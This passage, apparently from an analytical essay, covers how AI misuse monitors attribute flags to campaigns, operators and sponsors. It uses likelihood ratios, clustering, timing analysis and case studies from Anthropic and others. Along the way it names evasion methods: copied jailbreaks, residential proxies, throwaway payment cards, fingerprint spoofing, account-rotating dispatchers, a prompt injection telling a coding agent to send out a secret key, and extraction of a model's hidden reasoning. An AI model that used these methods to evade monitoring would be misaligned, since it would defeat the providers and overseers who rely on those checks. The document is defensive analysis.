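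Al-Mamory and Zhang state in *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* that most root causes of false alarms are not attacks. Network congestion, for example, can produce a burst of error messages that a detector misclassifies as someone mapping the network. Depending on the cause, the administrator might correct a setting, repair a machine, filter out the harmless alarms or block an attacker at the firewall. Removing false alarms also seems to help analysts with the alarms that remain. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), analysts had 47% lower precision and were 40% slower when 86% of alarms were false than when 50% were.

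A single fault in a misuse monitor can cause many false flags too. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched for hostility, jailbreaks and requests for harmful content in 777,453 English conversations, containing about 1.5 million user messages, from a public site where people try out and compare chatbots. They used OpenAI's moderation classifier and a detector that matched word patterns in eight categories. The pattern for aggressive demands often flagged users who merely asked the model to answer yes or no. An AI judge accepted only 13 of 79 sampled flags in that category as genuine. Correcting the pattern would remove many false flags at once, even though no attacker campaign produced them.

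### Five meanings of "the same cause"

Julisch's root cause is whatever an administrator can fix. Investigators who want to know which flags belong together may have something narrower in mind. Two misuse flags can have the same cause in at least five senses:

- the same prompt template, meaning text that people copy and reuse, perhaps with small changes
- the same tool, such as a program that sends requests to the model or carries out its instructions
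- the same infrastructure, such as a server, a network address or a set of accounts
- the same operator, who directs the activity
- the same sponsoring organisation, which pays for the activity or has it done on its behalf.

An organisation that runs its own campaign is both the sponsor and the operator. If it hires a freelancer and leaves the work to them, it is the sponsor and the freelancer is the operator.

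Suppose a political party hires two freelancers, Anna and Ben, to write posts while posing as ordinary voters. They work separately but send some of their requests through the same server. Clara, who has nothing to do with them, writes fake reviews for her shop. David is a student who wants to see whether a jailbreak works. Together, the four of them set off five flags.

| Flag | Template | Tool | Connection | Operator | Sponsor |
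|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public jailbreak | Free batch program | Shared server | Anna | Party |
| 2 | Ben's own wording | Free batch program | Shared server | Ben | Party |
| 3 | Anna's own wording | Anna's own script | Commercial VPN | Anna | Party |
| 4 | Public jailbreak | Free batch program | Clara's home | Clara | None |
| 5 | Public jailbreak | None | Commercial VPN | David | None |

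Each sense of cause produces a different grouping.

| Same cause means | Groups |
|---|---|
| Same template | 1, 4, 5 / 2 / 3 |
| Same tool | 1, 2, 4 / 3 / 5 |
| Same infrastructure | 1, 2 / 3, 5 / 4 |
| Same operator | 1, 3 / 2 / 4 / 5 |
| Same sponsor | 1, 2, 3 / 4 / 5 |

Each of the five groupings correctly answers a different question. Only grouping by sponsor puts all the party's work in one group, and grouping by template or by infrastructure separates Anna's two flags. A provider that grouped by template and banned the whole group would treat Anna, Clara and David as a single offender and miss Ben.

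### Copied prompts

Zeng and colleagues found that 37.4% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. Repetition was most common among jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules. The 6,403 jailbreak flags contained only 2,199 distinct texts, so a reviewer who read each text once would read about two-thirds fewer messages. No single template dominated. One version of a well-known public jailbreak accounted for 191 of the jailbreak flags, or 3%.

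These figures support premise 1 for templates, but only modestly, with an average of about three flags per text. They are also rough. The detector looks for phrases already known from jailbreaks, so it probably catches copied prompts more often than original ones, which would exaggerate the repetition. The count also treats a prompt with one changed word as a new text, which would understate the repetition. Julisch handled this second problem in network alarms by replacing the text of each suspicious message with the most frequent fragment it contained. The same step would group lightly edited copies of a jailbreak.

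The study counted texts, not users, so the 191 flags could come from anywhere from one to 191 users. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 on a site where people test models, so the rates may be quite different on a commercial service.

A private template can lead to a single operator. Anthropic removed an account in Kenya whose user had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. The user applied the same template, word for word, to promotions for Kenyan shops. But if a campaign has only one objective, the political posts and the shop promotions were separate campaigns, and a group based on the template would contain both.

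### Shared tools and shared infrastructure

Criminals can download tools as easily as prompts. PentAGI, for example, is a freely available program that uses AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic describes two actors who used public programs like it. One was a Russian speaker who stole data from hotel booking platforms for money and later attacked AI companies. The other was the French-speaking hacktivist with the stolen API keys, who attacked political parties and media in Europe. Anthropic found no connection between them, so grouping their flags by tool would be a merge error if the aim were to identify operators.

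Grouping by tool can also separate activity that belongs together. It would split up the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic judged to be one operation although they used different tools. One affiliate, the operator with the 1.8 million Android apps, also ran a shop for stolen card details. Another broke into software suppliers to reach their customers, and took data belonging to about 200 customers of one supplier.

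The published evidence for a single operation is that the attackers had similar approaches and objectives. This is fairly weak by itself, because many criminals steal credentials, copy customer data and demand money, and independent crews with that business model would look much alike. The investigators may have relied on more than they published. It is also unclear what "one operation" means when affiliates are involved. A central group that chose the victims would be the operator, but affiliates who chose their own victims and used the ShinyHunters name to frighten them into paying would be separate operators with, at most, a common sponsor.

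Infrastructure was more useful in the case of GTG-10007. GTG stands for "generative threat group", and Anthropic gives these numbers to actors it has caught misusing AI. GTG-10007 is a team of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, at least two of whom were undergraduates. They ran several lines of work in parallel: break-ins, mapping the networks of foreign governments, looking for unknown flaws in security products, developing malware, and collecting public documents with thirteen AI agents that ran on a schedule.

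A monitor that grouped these flags by subject would probably have produced five groups. The team's shared tools and infrastructure connected them, as did its records of targets and stolen credentials, which carried over between sessions. It is harder to call all this one campaign, because the team broke into a retailer's systems and extracted student data from an education company, and it isn't obvious that this served the same objective as mapping government networks.

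Shared infrastructure can also hide divisions between clients. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that hosted them all behind a single deployment. The sites supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. They published at least 8,913 articles, 318 of which were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly favoured its government. Anthropic could not identify the clients. The shared hosting links all the articles to the agency but doesn't show which ones had the same buyer.

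### Operators and sponsors

An investigator may be able to identify a sponsor without knowing who directs the work from day to day. Anthropic linked one influence operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the movement's political front. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But they used the same AI agent platform and the same instructions, and one of them loaded the movement's doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse. Anthropic thought somebody was probably assigning the work centrally but could not confirm it.

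Two surveillance units of the Iranian state had even less in common. They shared no code or staff, but each used Claude to solve the same problems with a government case management system, so their requests would look alike. Those software problems are close to a root cause in Julisch's sense, although an AI provider would not want to fix them.

Anthropic's GTG labels do not all refer to the same kind of unit. GTG-54006 is one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. GTG-34001 covers three operations by three Iranian propaganda institutions, and GTG-24015 covers four accounts whose users supplied several Russian state media outlets. Counting GTG numbers to estimate how many operators misuse Claude would therefore mix individuals with parts of governments.

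The Bangladeshi case is simple because several senses of "cause" give the same grouping. The operator used a script to request 15 headlines, 3 false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories amounts to about 100 batches. Grouping by template, tool or operator would put all the batches in one group, whichever account they came from.

### How threat intelligence draws the lines

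Firms that track hackers have had to decide when to attribute similar attacks to a single attacker. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its rules for this in *From clusters to actors* (Wilhoit and Falcone, September 2025). Analysts start with an activity cluster and promote it as the evidence improves. They use "campaign" for activity whose purpose they understand.

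| Term | What it asserts | What it usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster | Some events seem to be connected | Two or more events with similar indicators, methods, victims or timing |
| Campaign | The activity is coordinated and has a definite objective | An understanding of the objective and of how the phases fit together |
| Temporary threat group | A single actor is responsible | Six months of observation and detailed matches, such as unusual tool settings |
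| Named threat actor | The actor is distinct from all others known | High confidence, several reliable sources, and several items of evidence each about the adversary, infrastructure, capabilities and victims |

Analysts who create a cluster must write down why they think the events are linked by more than coincidence, but they don't need to know who is responsible. For example, two financial institutions might report malicious files with the same digital fingerprint, and a blog post might link that fingerprint to a suspected phishing campaign. This is enough for a cluster but not for a threat group, because many attackers can use the same file. Unit 42 treats common tools, public exploits and generic infrastructure as weak indicators at every level, and looks for contradictory evidence such as a sudden change of methods.

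Under these rules, flags 1 and 2 from the invented example could form a cluster because they share a server and a tool. An analyst would need further observation to discover that Anna and Ben work separately. The levels express how confident an analyst is that one actor is responsible, whereas the five senses of cause are different relations between flags. With more evidence, an analyst may be able to reclassify a cluster as a named actor, but the users of a public jailbreak are different people regardless of how much evidence the analyst collects.

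Unit 42 waits six months to reduce the risk of attributing unrelated, opportunistic events to one actor, but waives the rule if an incident yields a lot of good evidence early. An AI provider can't wait that long before it acts. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The provider can ban accounts based on each one's activity and decide later whether they share an operator. But if it deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, its investigators would have to save evidence before they knew which of it would matter.

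### Matching the cause to the decision

Templates are the right unit for improving a model or a monitor. If 191 flags contain the same jailbreak, developers can test the model against it once and train the model to refuse it, without knowing how many people sent it. They can likewise correct a faulty pattern without knowing how many people triggered false flags. In both cases the provider can act on a root cause, much as Julisch's administrators did, although people may keep sending a jailbreak for some time after it stops working.

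Tools matter more for detection, because a monitor that recognises an attack program's behaviour can catch its next user, even one with no link to earlier cases. This helps as long as nobody treats all the cases grouped this way as the work of a single operator. Legitimate security testers may also use a public program like PentAGI, so a match with the tool alone would be a poor reason for a ban.

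Infrastructure is useful to other companies because they can look for it in their own records. Anthropic published the deployment identifier that ties the 70 fake news sites to one account, along with a sample of the sites. A social media platform can search for links to those sites without seeing any conversations with Claude.

Bans should target whoever misused the account, who isn't always its owner. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) studies this problem in business advertising accounts. If the owner runs fraudulent ads, the platform penalises the owner, but if an intruder has taken over the account, the platform restores it to the owner. The ads can look the same in both cases. Every method tested made the same error most often, which was to mistake an abusive owner for a hijacked one. An AI provider faces the same choice when flags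 appear on a customer's API key.

The sponsor's identity matters to a government considering sanctions, or to voters who want to know who paid for a campaign. Naming a sponsor takes the most evidence and carries the greatest risk. Unit 42 warns that a wrong attribution can lead defenders to set the wrong priorities, and that an attacker may retaliate after being named. A provider seldom needs to know the sponsor to stop the activity on its own service. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 70 news sites without knowing who the clients were.

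Premise 1 has to hold for operators specifically if investigators want to find operators. The person with 29 accounts and the advertising agency with 70 sites show that one operator can be responsible for a lot of flagged activity. They don't show how much of the total comes from such operators, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. The repeated jailbreaks don't show this either, since a thousand copies of a public prompt may come from a thousand people.

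## How much a shared trait shows

An investigator looking for operators often starts with two flagged accounts that share a trait, such as a payment card or an unusual way of attacking a network. Link evidence is any shared trait that bears on whether two flags have the same operator. For premise 2 to hold, accounts in the same campaign must usually share the trait, and unrelated accounts must rarely share it. Statisticians have a standard way to measure both.

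### The likelihood ratio

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they need to know whether two records, such as a hospital file and a tax return, concern the same person. A common solution goes back to a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, explains it with two probabilities. The first, m, is the probability that the records share a trait if they concern the same person. The second, u, is the probability that they share it if they concern different people. The likelihood ratio is m divided by u, and a match multiplies the odds by that amount:

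odds after the match = odds before × m / u

Two records of the same person might agree on date of birth 98% of the time, with errors accounting for the rest. Records of two strangers from a population with ages spread evenly over thirty years would agree about once in 10,000 times. A match therefore multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by 0.98 / 0.0001, or 9,800, while a match on sex only doubles them.

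The Australian Bureau of Statistics points out that the strength of a match depends mainly on u, because m can't exceed 1, while u can be one in a million or less. In official records, m mostly reflects typing errors and changes such as moving house. With misuse flags, m also reflects how careful the operator is, since someone who uses a new card for every account lowers it on purpose.

The odds that two flagged accounts have the same operator are usually very low before any traits are compared. Suppose one ring owns 20 of a provider's 200,000 flagged accounts. For any account in the ring, only 19 of the other 199,999 have the same operator, so the odds that a randomly chosen second account does are about 1 to 10,000. A shared trait would have to multiply those odds by about 10,000 to make a common operator as likely as not.

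### Two attack techniques in 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts shows how common some traits are among attackers. They chose accounts that were banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and had records detailed enough to classify. They extracted attack techniques from the summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

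Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network. Take an account that did one of these things. An unrelated account has the same trait with a probability equal to its overall frequency. If accounts in one campaign always match, a second account from the same campaign has it with probability 1. The likelihood ratios are then

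malware development: 1 / (560/832) ≈ 1.5
lateral movement: 1 / (54/832) ≈ 15.4

Sharing both traits multiplies the odds that a pair of accounts belongs together by about 23, from 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 440. An investigator who linked every such pair would make about 440 wrong links for each right one. If a pair also shared three more of the most common techniques (disguising files, collecting data from a computer and disabling its defences), the odds would still be only about 1 to 87.

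These ratios are upper limits because accounts in one campaign don't always share the same traits. An operator might write malware on one account and break into networks with another. If an account in the same campaign had only a 50% chance of sharing the lateral movement, the ratio for that trait would fall to 7.7. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the two traits are independent among unrelated accounts, but people who break into networks may be more likely than others to write malware.

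The calculation also treats these banned accounts as typical of all flagged accounts, which include those of spammers and fraudsters. If hackers made up a twentieth of a larger pool and nobody else did any lateral movement, a match would be twenty times as strong as evidence, but there would also be twenty times as many candidates, so the final odds would be the same. A more serious problem is that the accounts were selected for their detailed records. Accounts with fuller records probably show more techniques, so lateral movement may be rarer among hackers in general, which would make a match stronger evidence.

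Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A hacktivist, several separate criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Skill would help to identify an operator if few people could run a sophisticated attack, but when a model supplies the skill, many unrelated accounts can have it, so u rises.

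Guru and colleagues found that skill is also a poor guide to risk. Their risk score adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The most dangerous actor in the study, GTG-1002, ran an espionage campaign largely through AI agents. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, and stood out for how it chained them together.

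### Addresses, cards and devices

Attack technique is only one of the traits that a provider may be able to compare.

| Trait | Among unrelated accounts | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Common where many customers share one | A rented proxy |
| Payment card | Probably rare | A new virtual card |
| Device | Many share the same browser features | Software that alters them |
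| Prompt structure | Common for public templates | Rewording |
| Attack technique | Shared by 6.5% to 67% in the examples above | A different way to attack |
| Timing | Rare, but normal within one company | Sometimes a loss of speed |
| Stated target | Depends on how prominent the target is | Easy to hide, hard to change |

A home IP address used to identify one household. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, explains that internet providers short of addresses now put hundreds or even thousands of customers behind a single one, especially in Africa and parts of Asia. If an AI provider used the same likelihood ratio for a shared address everywhere, it would wrongly link far more users in those places. Websites already limit traffic from such addresses three times as often as traffic from others, although it is no more likely to come from bots. Giotsas and Fayed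 trained a model that distinguishes these addresses from private ones and from VPNs with 98% accuracy, so an AI provider could give these addresses less weight.

An attacker can also rent other people's home IP addresses through a residential proxy network. NetNut, one of the largest, controlled at least 2 million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that 316 distinct clusters of attackers used suspected NetNut addresses in a single week of June 2026. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* gives a higher count for the IPIDEA network in one week of January. Two accounts that use the same network may therefore have nothing else in common. Renting addresses also lowers m, because one operator's accounts can each appear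 to come from a different home.

A shared payment card can be much stronger evidence. Suppose unrelated flagged accounts share a card once in 100,000 pairs, and accounts with the same operator do so half the time. A match would then multiply the odds that two accounts have the same operator by 50,000, so odds of 1 to 10,000 would become 5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but shared payment methods have helped in practice. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic report that lists them among the signs of one distillation campaign, an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Operators can easily avoid sharing cards. Anthropic later found that the Chinese company Alibaba had used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies. If operators routinely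 use a new card for each account, an investigator can infer almost nothing from the lack of a match.

Device evidence usually means a browser fingerprint, a combination of features such as the screen size and the graphics chip. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) combined 13 features and found that about 60% of the US users in its sample had a unique fingerprint. The other 40% had the same fingerprint as someone else, and that figure would probably be higher among a provider's millions of users. Some of the attackers whom Guru and colleagues studied had Claude write code to evade fingerprinting. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, large services combine fingerprints with behavioural evidence because traditional identifiers are unreliable against adversaries. Software that calls a model directly may have no browser to fingerprint.

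### Prompts and tool use

An operator can change a card in minutes, but working habits may be harder to change. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested whether these habits can link AI sessions. In their scenario, an attacker hides instructions in material that a company's AI agents read, such as a comment telling a coding agent to send out a secret key. They generated 2,000 sessions, of which 70% were harmless, 15% were isolated attacks and 15% belonged to campaigns by invented attackers. They scored each pair of sessions for similarity.

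| Trait compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sequence of tools and errors | 0.78 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.71 |
| Pauses between steps | 0.56 |
| Tools and wording combined | 0.82 |

The AUC was 0.82, meaning that a pair from one campaign outscored a pair from two campaigns 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. If the scores of related and unrelated pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 1% of unrelated pairs would catch about 15% of related ones. The likelihood ratio would then be about 15, roughly the same as for lateral movement, and the odds that a pair above the threshold is related would still be only about 1 to 660.

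Wording was useful partly because each invented attacker had a writing style. In another test, Park and colleagues gave each attacker two styles and let many attackers share each style. They then compared pairs with the same attacker but different styles against pairs with different attackers but the same style. The AUC for wording fell to 0.271, so wording usually ranked the pair from different attackers higher. The AUC for tool use was higher, at 0.686. Real operators who copy public jailbreaks would cause the same confusion. *TeleTwin* (2026) observes that language models make it easy for social media campaigns to avoid posting matching text.

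Simple disguises, such as rewording prompts and shuffling tools, lowered the combined AUC only from 0.816 to 0.807. Park and colleagues used only artificial campaigns and did not test an attacker who could see the scores and adjust to them.

### Clio and the spam network

Anthropic had grouped real conversations by content two years earlier. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises large numbers of conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading each one. A model first extracts facets from every conversation, such as its topic or language. A second model then turns one facet, such as a sentence about the topic, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

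Clio then groups the embeddings using k-means. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

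For ordinary research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts to protect privacy. Safety investigators don't apply this limit and can trace a group back to its accounts. In one run, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, dates this to late September 2024. The accounts were automated and produced spam to raise websites' search rankings. Anthropic removed the network for coordinated abuse, which broke the rules even though no single conversation did.

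The group was only a lead. Many unrelated businesses want search-engine keywords, and k-means puts every conversation into some group whether or not anything connects it to the rest. Tamkin and colleagues say that investigators examined the accounts further before removing them, but not what evidence convinced them. Anthropic did not act automatically on Clio's groups alone. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it would be little help against an operator with two or three flags.

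*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) converts suspicious prompts into short binary fingerprints that preserve much of the meaning but are designed to prevent anyone from reconstructing the text. Two services could compare fingerprints and discover that they had received similar attacks without showing each other their users' messages. They would still need other evidence that the same operator was behind the attacks.

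### Timing

Timing hardly helped when Park and colleagues tested the pauses within each session. Timing can be much more informative when several accounts depend on one piece of software. A distillation campaign may spread its requests over thousands of accounts, and it needs code to decide which account sends the next one. Khilar calls this code the dispatcher.

Suppose eight copies of a program share forty accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and then takes the next account on a common list. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and whenever one falls idle, another soon starts. If Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has running at a given moment, the occupancy ratio is

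R = Var(ΣXᵢ) / ΣVar(Xᵢ)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates over time. Forty independent users give R = 1. If exactly eight accounts are busy at every moment, the total never changes and R = 0.

Taking turns is stronger evidence that two accounts belong together than resemblance is. Strangers who download the same dispatcher have similar habits, but one stranger's accounts don't take turns with another's. Khilar placed simulated campaigns among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in recorded traffic and treated a fifth of each campaign's accounts as known. For several kinds of dispatcher, ranking accounts by timing placed the campaign's remaining accounts above others with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes. A search of the same traffic for rotating dispatchers, with no known accounts to start from, failed.

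Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a dispatcher that rotates through accounts. An operator can avoid detection by giving each copy of the program its own account. This does not slow the campaign when usage limits are loose. When limits are tight and the operator can run few copies at once, the campaign runs at only 55% to 61% of its original speed.

A provider could also test a suspected link between accounts by experiment. It secretly picks some answers at random and delays the end of each by a fraction of a second. If the program that receives a delayed answer sends its next request from another account, that request is late too. Comparing the timing of requests after delayed and normal answers shows whether the accounts are connected, and coincidences such as a shared working day can't explain the difference. But a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts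 would produce the same result, as would a proxy service with many customers.

### Stated targets

The target is one of the hardest things for an operator to change, because attacking it is the purpose of the campaign. The operator can more easily hide it, for instance by replacing a company's name with a code. How much a shared target shows depends on what it is. Two accounts that both ask about the staff of one small drone manufacturer are more likely to have the same operator than two that both mention a Ukrainian ministry. Unrelated criminals also rush to exploit newly announced software flaws, so they may attack the same systems in the same week.

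Even flags that share an unusual technique and a specific target can belong to different campaigns. The Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek both tried to extract the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Opus models. Each answer came with a coded reference to the reasoning, which both companies saved. They then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Anthropic treats these as two separate campaigns.

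### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Splink uses the base-2 logarithm of each trait's likelihood ratio as the trait's weight. In the example of the banned accounts, the starting odds of 1 to 10,000 have a weight of −13.3. Malware development adds 0.6 and lateral movement adds 3.9, for a total of −8.8. A total above zero would mean that a common operator was more likely than not.

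The sum is correct only if the traits are independent. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used remote services, such as remote desktop logins, so a match on that trait could multiply the odds by about 76 or more. In ATT&CK, using these services is a form of lateral movement, so two accounts that match on remote services also match on lateral movement. The second match adds no information, but counting it would multiply the odds by another 15.4, for a total of almost 1,200.

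Several traits can also come from one source. Suppose one seller supplies 1% of all flagged accounts and sets each of them up with the same brand of proxy, the same email service and cards from the same bank, and nobody else uses any of the three. If an analyst treats the three matches between two of these accounts as independent, the likelihood ratio is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, which turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into 100 to 1 in favour of a single operator. But the matches show only that both accounts came from the same seller, so the correct ratio is at most 100, which leaves the odds at least 100 to 1 against.

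To avoid this error, an investigator can ask how much each new trait adds once the earlier ones are known:

ratio for A and B = P(A | same) / P(A | different) × P(B | A, same) / P(B | A, different)

Here "same" and "different" refer to the operator. Once an investigator knows that both accounts use the seller's proxy (A), the shared email service (B) is certain either way, so the second fraction is 1.

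Combining evidence from different sources can help a great deal. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well request content alone could expose simulated campaigns of 50 accounts among real chat users. When one of the tests raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. When the method started with 30% of the campaign's accounts already known, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign. A provider might find those first accounts through a shared card, then use content to find others with different cards. The result is optimistic because Khilar used the correct answers to set the thresholds and gave the method the campaign's size.

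Errors in the records can also create false matches. The study of banned accounts, for example, identified techniques from summaries of activity, which could be mistaken. Unit 42 gives every piece of evidence default scores for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content, and analysts could use these scores to discount a doubtful match.

Setting the weights by hand invites bias. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes how the security company FireEye addressed this when comparing thousands of clusters of attacker activity. Its model gives more weight to rare traits, such as custom malware, than to common ones, such as targeted phishing emails. It scores similarity separately for each topic, including malware and infrastructure, then combines the scores. The analysts could not agree on objective weights for the topics, so they split well-documented groups into thousands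 of artificial clusters and fitted the weights that best predicted which clusters came from the same group. Fitting all the weights together can also reduce double counting, because two topics that usually match together need not both get full weight.

The artificial clusters are probably easier to match than real ones, since analysts assembled the original groups from many of the same traits. An AI provider could fit weights the same way, using accounts it has already traced to one operator, such as the 29 in Bangladesh. But the weights would reflect the habits of operators the provider had caught, and more careful operators may share fewer of those traits across their accounts.

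## Separating campaigns that run at the same time

A likelihood ratio compares two flags or accounts at a time. An investigator has to sort thousands of flags at once, from campaigns that may all be running on the same afternoon. Premise 3 requires that flags from one campaign still resemble each other and differ from the rest under those conditions.

Campaigns can overlap to different degrees. Two fraud rings may be active on the same day but use separate accounts, cards and network addresses. They may also share infrastructure, for instance because both bought accounts from one seller or rent the same residential proxies. Campaigns are hardest to separate when two operators share one account. This can happen when both are customers of a proxy service, an intermediary that sends many customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls.

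When campaigns overlap in time, their records get mixed together, but each campaign's traits stay intact. Shared infrastructure makes unrelated flags look related. A shared account mixes two campaigns before the investigator compares anything. Research on network attacks has dealt mainly with overlap in time.

### Two attacks with interleaved alerts

*Architectures for Detecting Interleaved Multi-stage Network Attacks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Shawly, Elghariani and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the alerts from two attacks arrive mixed together. A hidden Markov model describes a process whose stages can't be observed directly, which here are the steps of an attack. The visible signs of those steps are alerts. A model trained on an earlier attack stores the probability of moving from each stage to another and the probability of each kind of alert at each stage. Given a series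 of alerts, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of stages.

An invented attack with two stages, scanning and breaking in, shows how a stranger's alert can mislead such a model. At each new alert, an attacker who has been scanning is still scanning with probability 0.8 and has moved on to breaking in with probability 0.2. Nobody goes back to scanning. An exploit alert has a probability of 0.01 during scanning and 0.8 during a break-in. When one arrives, the two explanations compare as follows:

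still scanning: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
breaking in: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The model correctly favours a break-in by 20 to 1. Then somebody else pings the same server, which means sending it a short message to check that it is running. A ping alert has a probability of 0.9 during scanning and 0.01 during a break-in:

still scanning at both alerts: 0.008 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.00576
breaking in at both alerts: 0.16 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0016

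The model now favours scanning by 3.6 to 1. One unrelated ping has hidden the break-in.

Shawly and colleagues built two systems to handle attacks that run at the same time. Architecture I leaves the alerts mixed. Each model puts all alerts that its own attack never produces into one extra category, and returns to the first stage when such an alert arrives. Architecture II sorts the alerts into separate streams before any model processes them. Two alerts go into the same stream if they share a source or a target, or if the target of the earlier one is the source of the later one, as when an intruder moves from machine to machine. The system then runs every stream through every model and keeps the best match.

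No standard public dataset contained simultaneous attacks of this kind, so the researchers made one. They took two staged attacks from DARPA's 2000 recordings, in which an intruder hijacks machines and uses them to flood a target with traffic. The attacks produced about 3,500 and 2,000 alerts. Because the attacks had taken place at different times, the researchers altered timestamps to mix the two in four increasingly tangled patterns. They also changed the addresses of the machines that the second attack hit.

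In the most tangled pattern, Architecture I assigned the wrong stage to 77% of alerts and Architecture II to 22%. Architecture I detected only one of the five stages in each attack, while Architecture II detected four or five. Architecture I also showed the first attack progressing faster, although the second was well ahead, so a defender who relied on it would have responded to the wrong attack first.

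Architecture II's error rate was the same in all four patterns because Shawly and colleagues assumed that the sorting step makes no errors. However mixed the alerts were, each model received only those of a single attack. The researchers also gave the second attack different victims, which made the two easy to tell apart by address. The study shows how much a defender gains from separating two attacks correctly, but not how often that is possible. Architecture II got worse when the researchers added false alarms, because some of these alarms ended up in the attacks' streams.

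### Contests and live alerts

Hacking contests come closer to real simultaneous attacks, because several teams work on the same problem for hours. *SAGE* (Nadeem, Verwer and Yang, 2021) used 330,270 alerts from a contest in which six student teams broke into the network of a fictitious car company. The program discards repeated alerts and combines bursts of alerts into episodes. It orders the episodes for each attacker-victim pair and learns which paths lead to serious outcomes such as data theft. It then draws one graph for each objective on each victim, 93 in all.

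One of these graphs shows three teams stealing data from the same machine through the same service. Team 1 succeeded after 5.8 hours and found another route after 7.5 hours. The graph shows each team's path in its own line style, and the program could tell the teams apart because their machines had fixed network addresses. Without those addresses, an investigator would have three sets of alerts with the same victim, service and objective.

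The teams' behaviour might still have distinguished them, since two of the three manipulated user accounts on the way to the data and Team 1 did not. But the teams changed as they learned. When a team attacked the same objective more than once, the later attempt was shorter than the first in 84.5% of cases, so a team's late alerts may not look much like its early ones. Nadeem and colleagues compared strategies but did not test whether behaviour alone could identify a team. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) extends the work to alerts from a commercial security operations centre and aims to predict an attacker's next move.

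*Near Real-time Learning and Extraction of Attack Models from Intrusion Alerts* (Yang, Okutan and colleagues, 2021) describes ASSERT, a system that has run on live alerts from an unknown mix of attackers. A centre at Indiana University sent it about 25,000 alerts an hour. ASSERT first collects alerts that are close in time and involve the same outside address, including any onward movement inside the network. It describes each collection by the kind of attack, the service under attack, the direction of movement and the speed. If the description fits an existing model of attack behaviour, ASSERT adds the collection to that model. Otherwise it starts a new model. It merges models that later become similar.

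This usually left analysts with 20 to 25 models to look at. Most of them reflected constant scanning or false alarms. One, in July 2020, consisted of about 300 alerts for attacks on Kerberos, a system that checks users' identities. Those alerts could easily have gone unnoticed among the rest.

The researchers warn that alerts with similar times and attributes may come from different attackers. They accept this because they follow common advice to focus more on how attacks work and what they target than on who is responsible. Like DeepCASE, ASSERT therefore groups similar behaviour and may put two attackers in one model.

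### Keeping several explanations open

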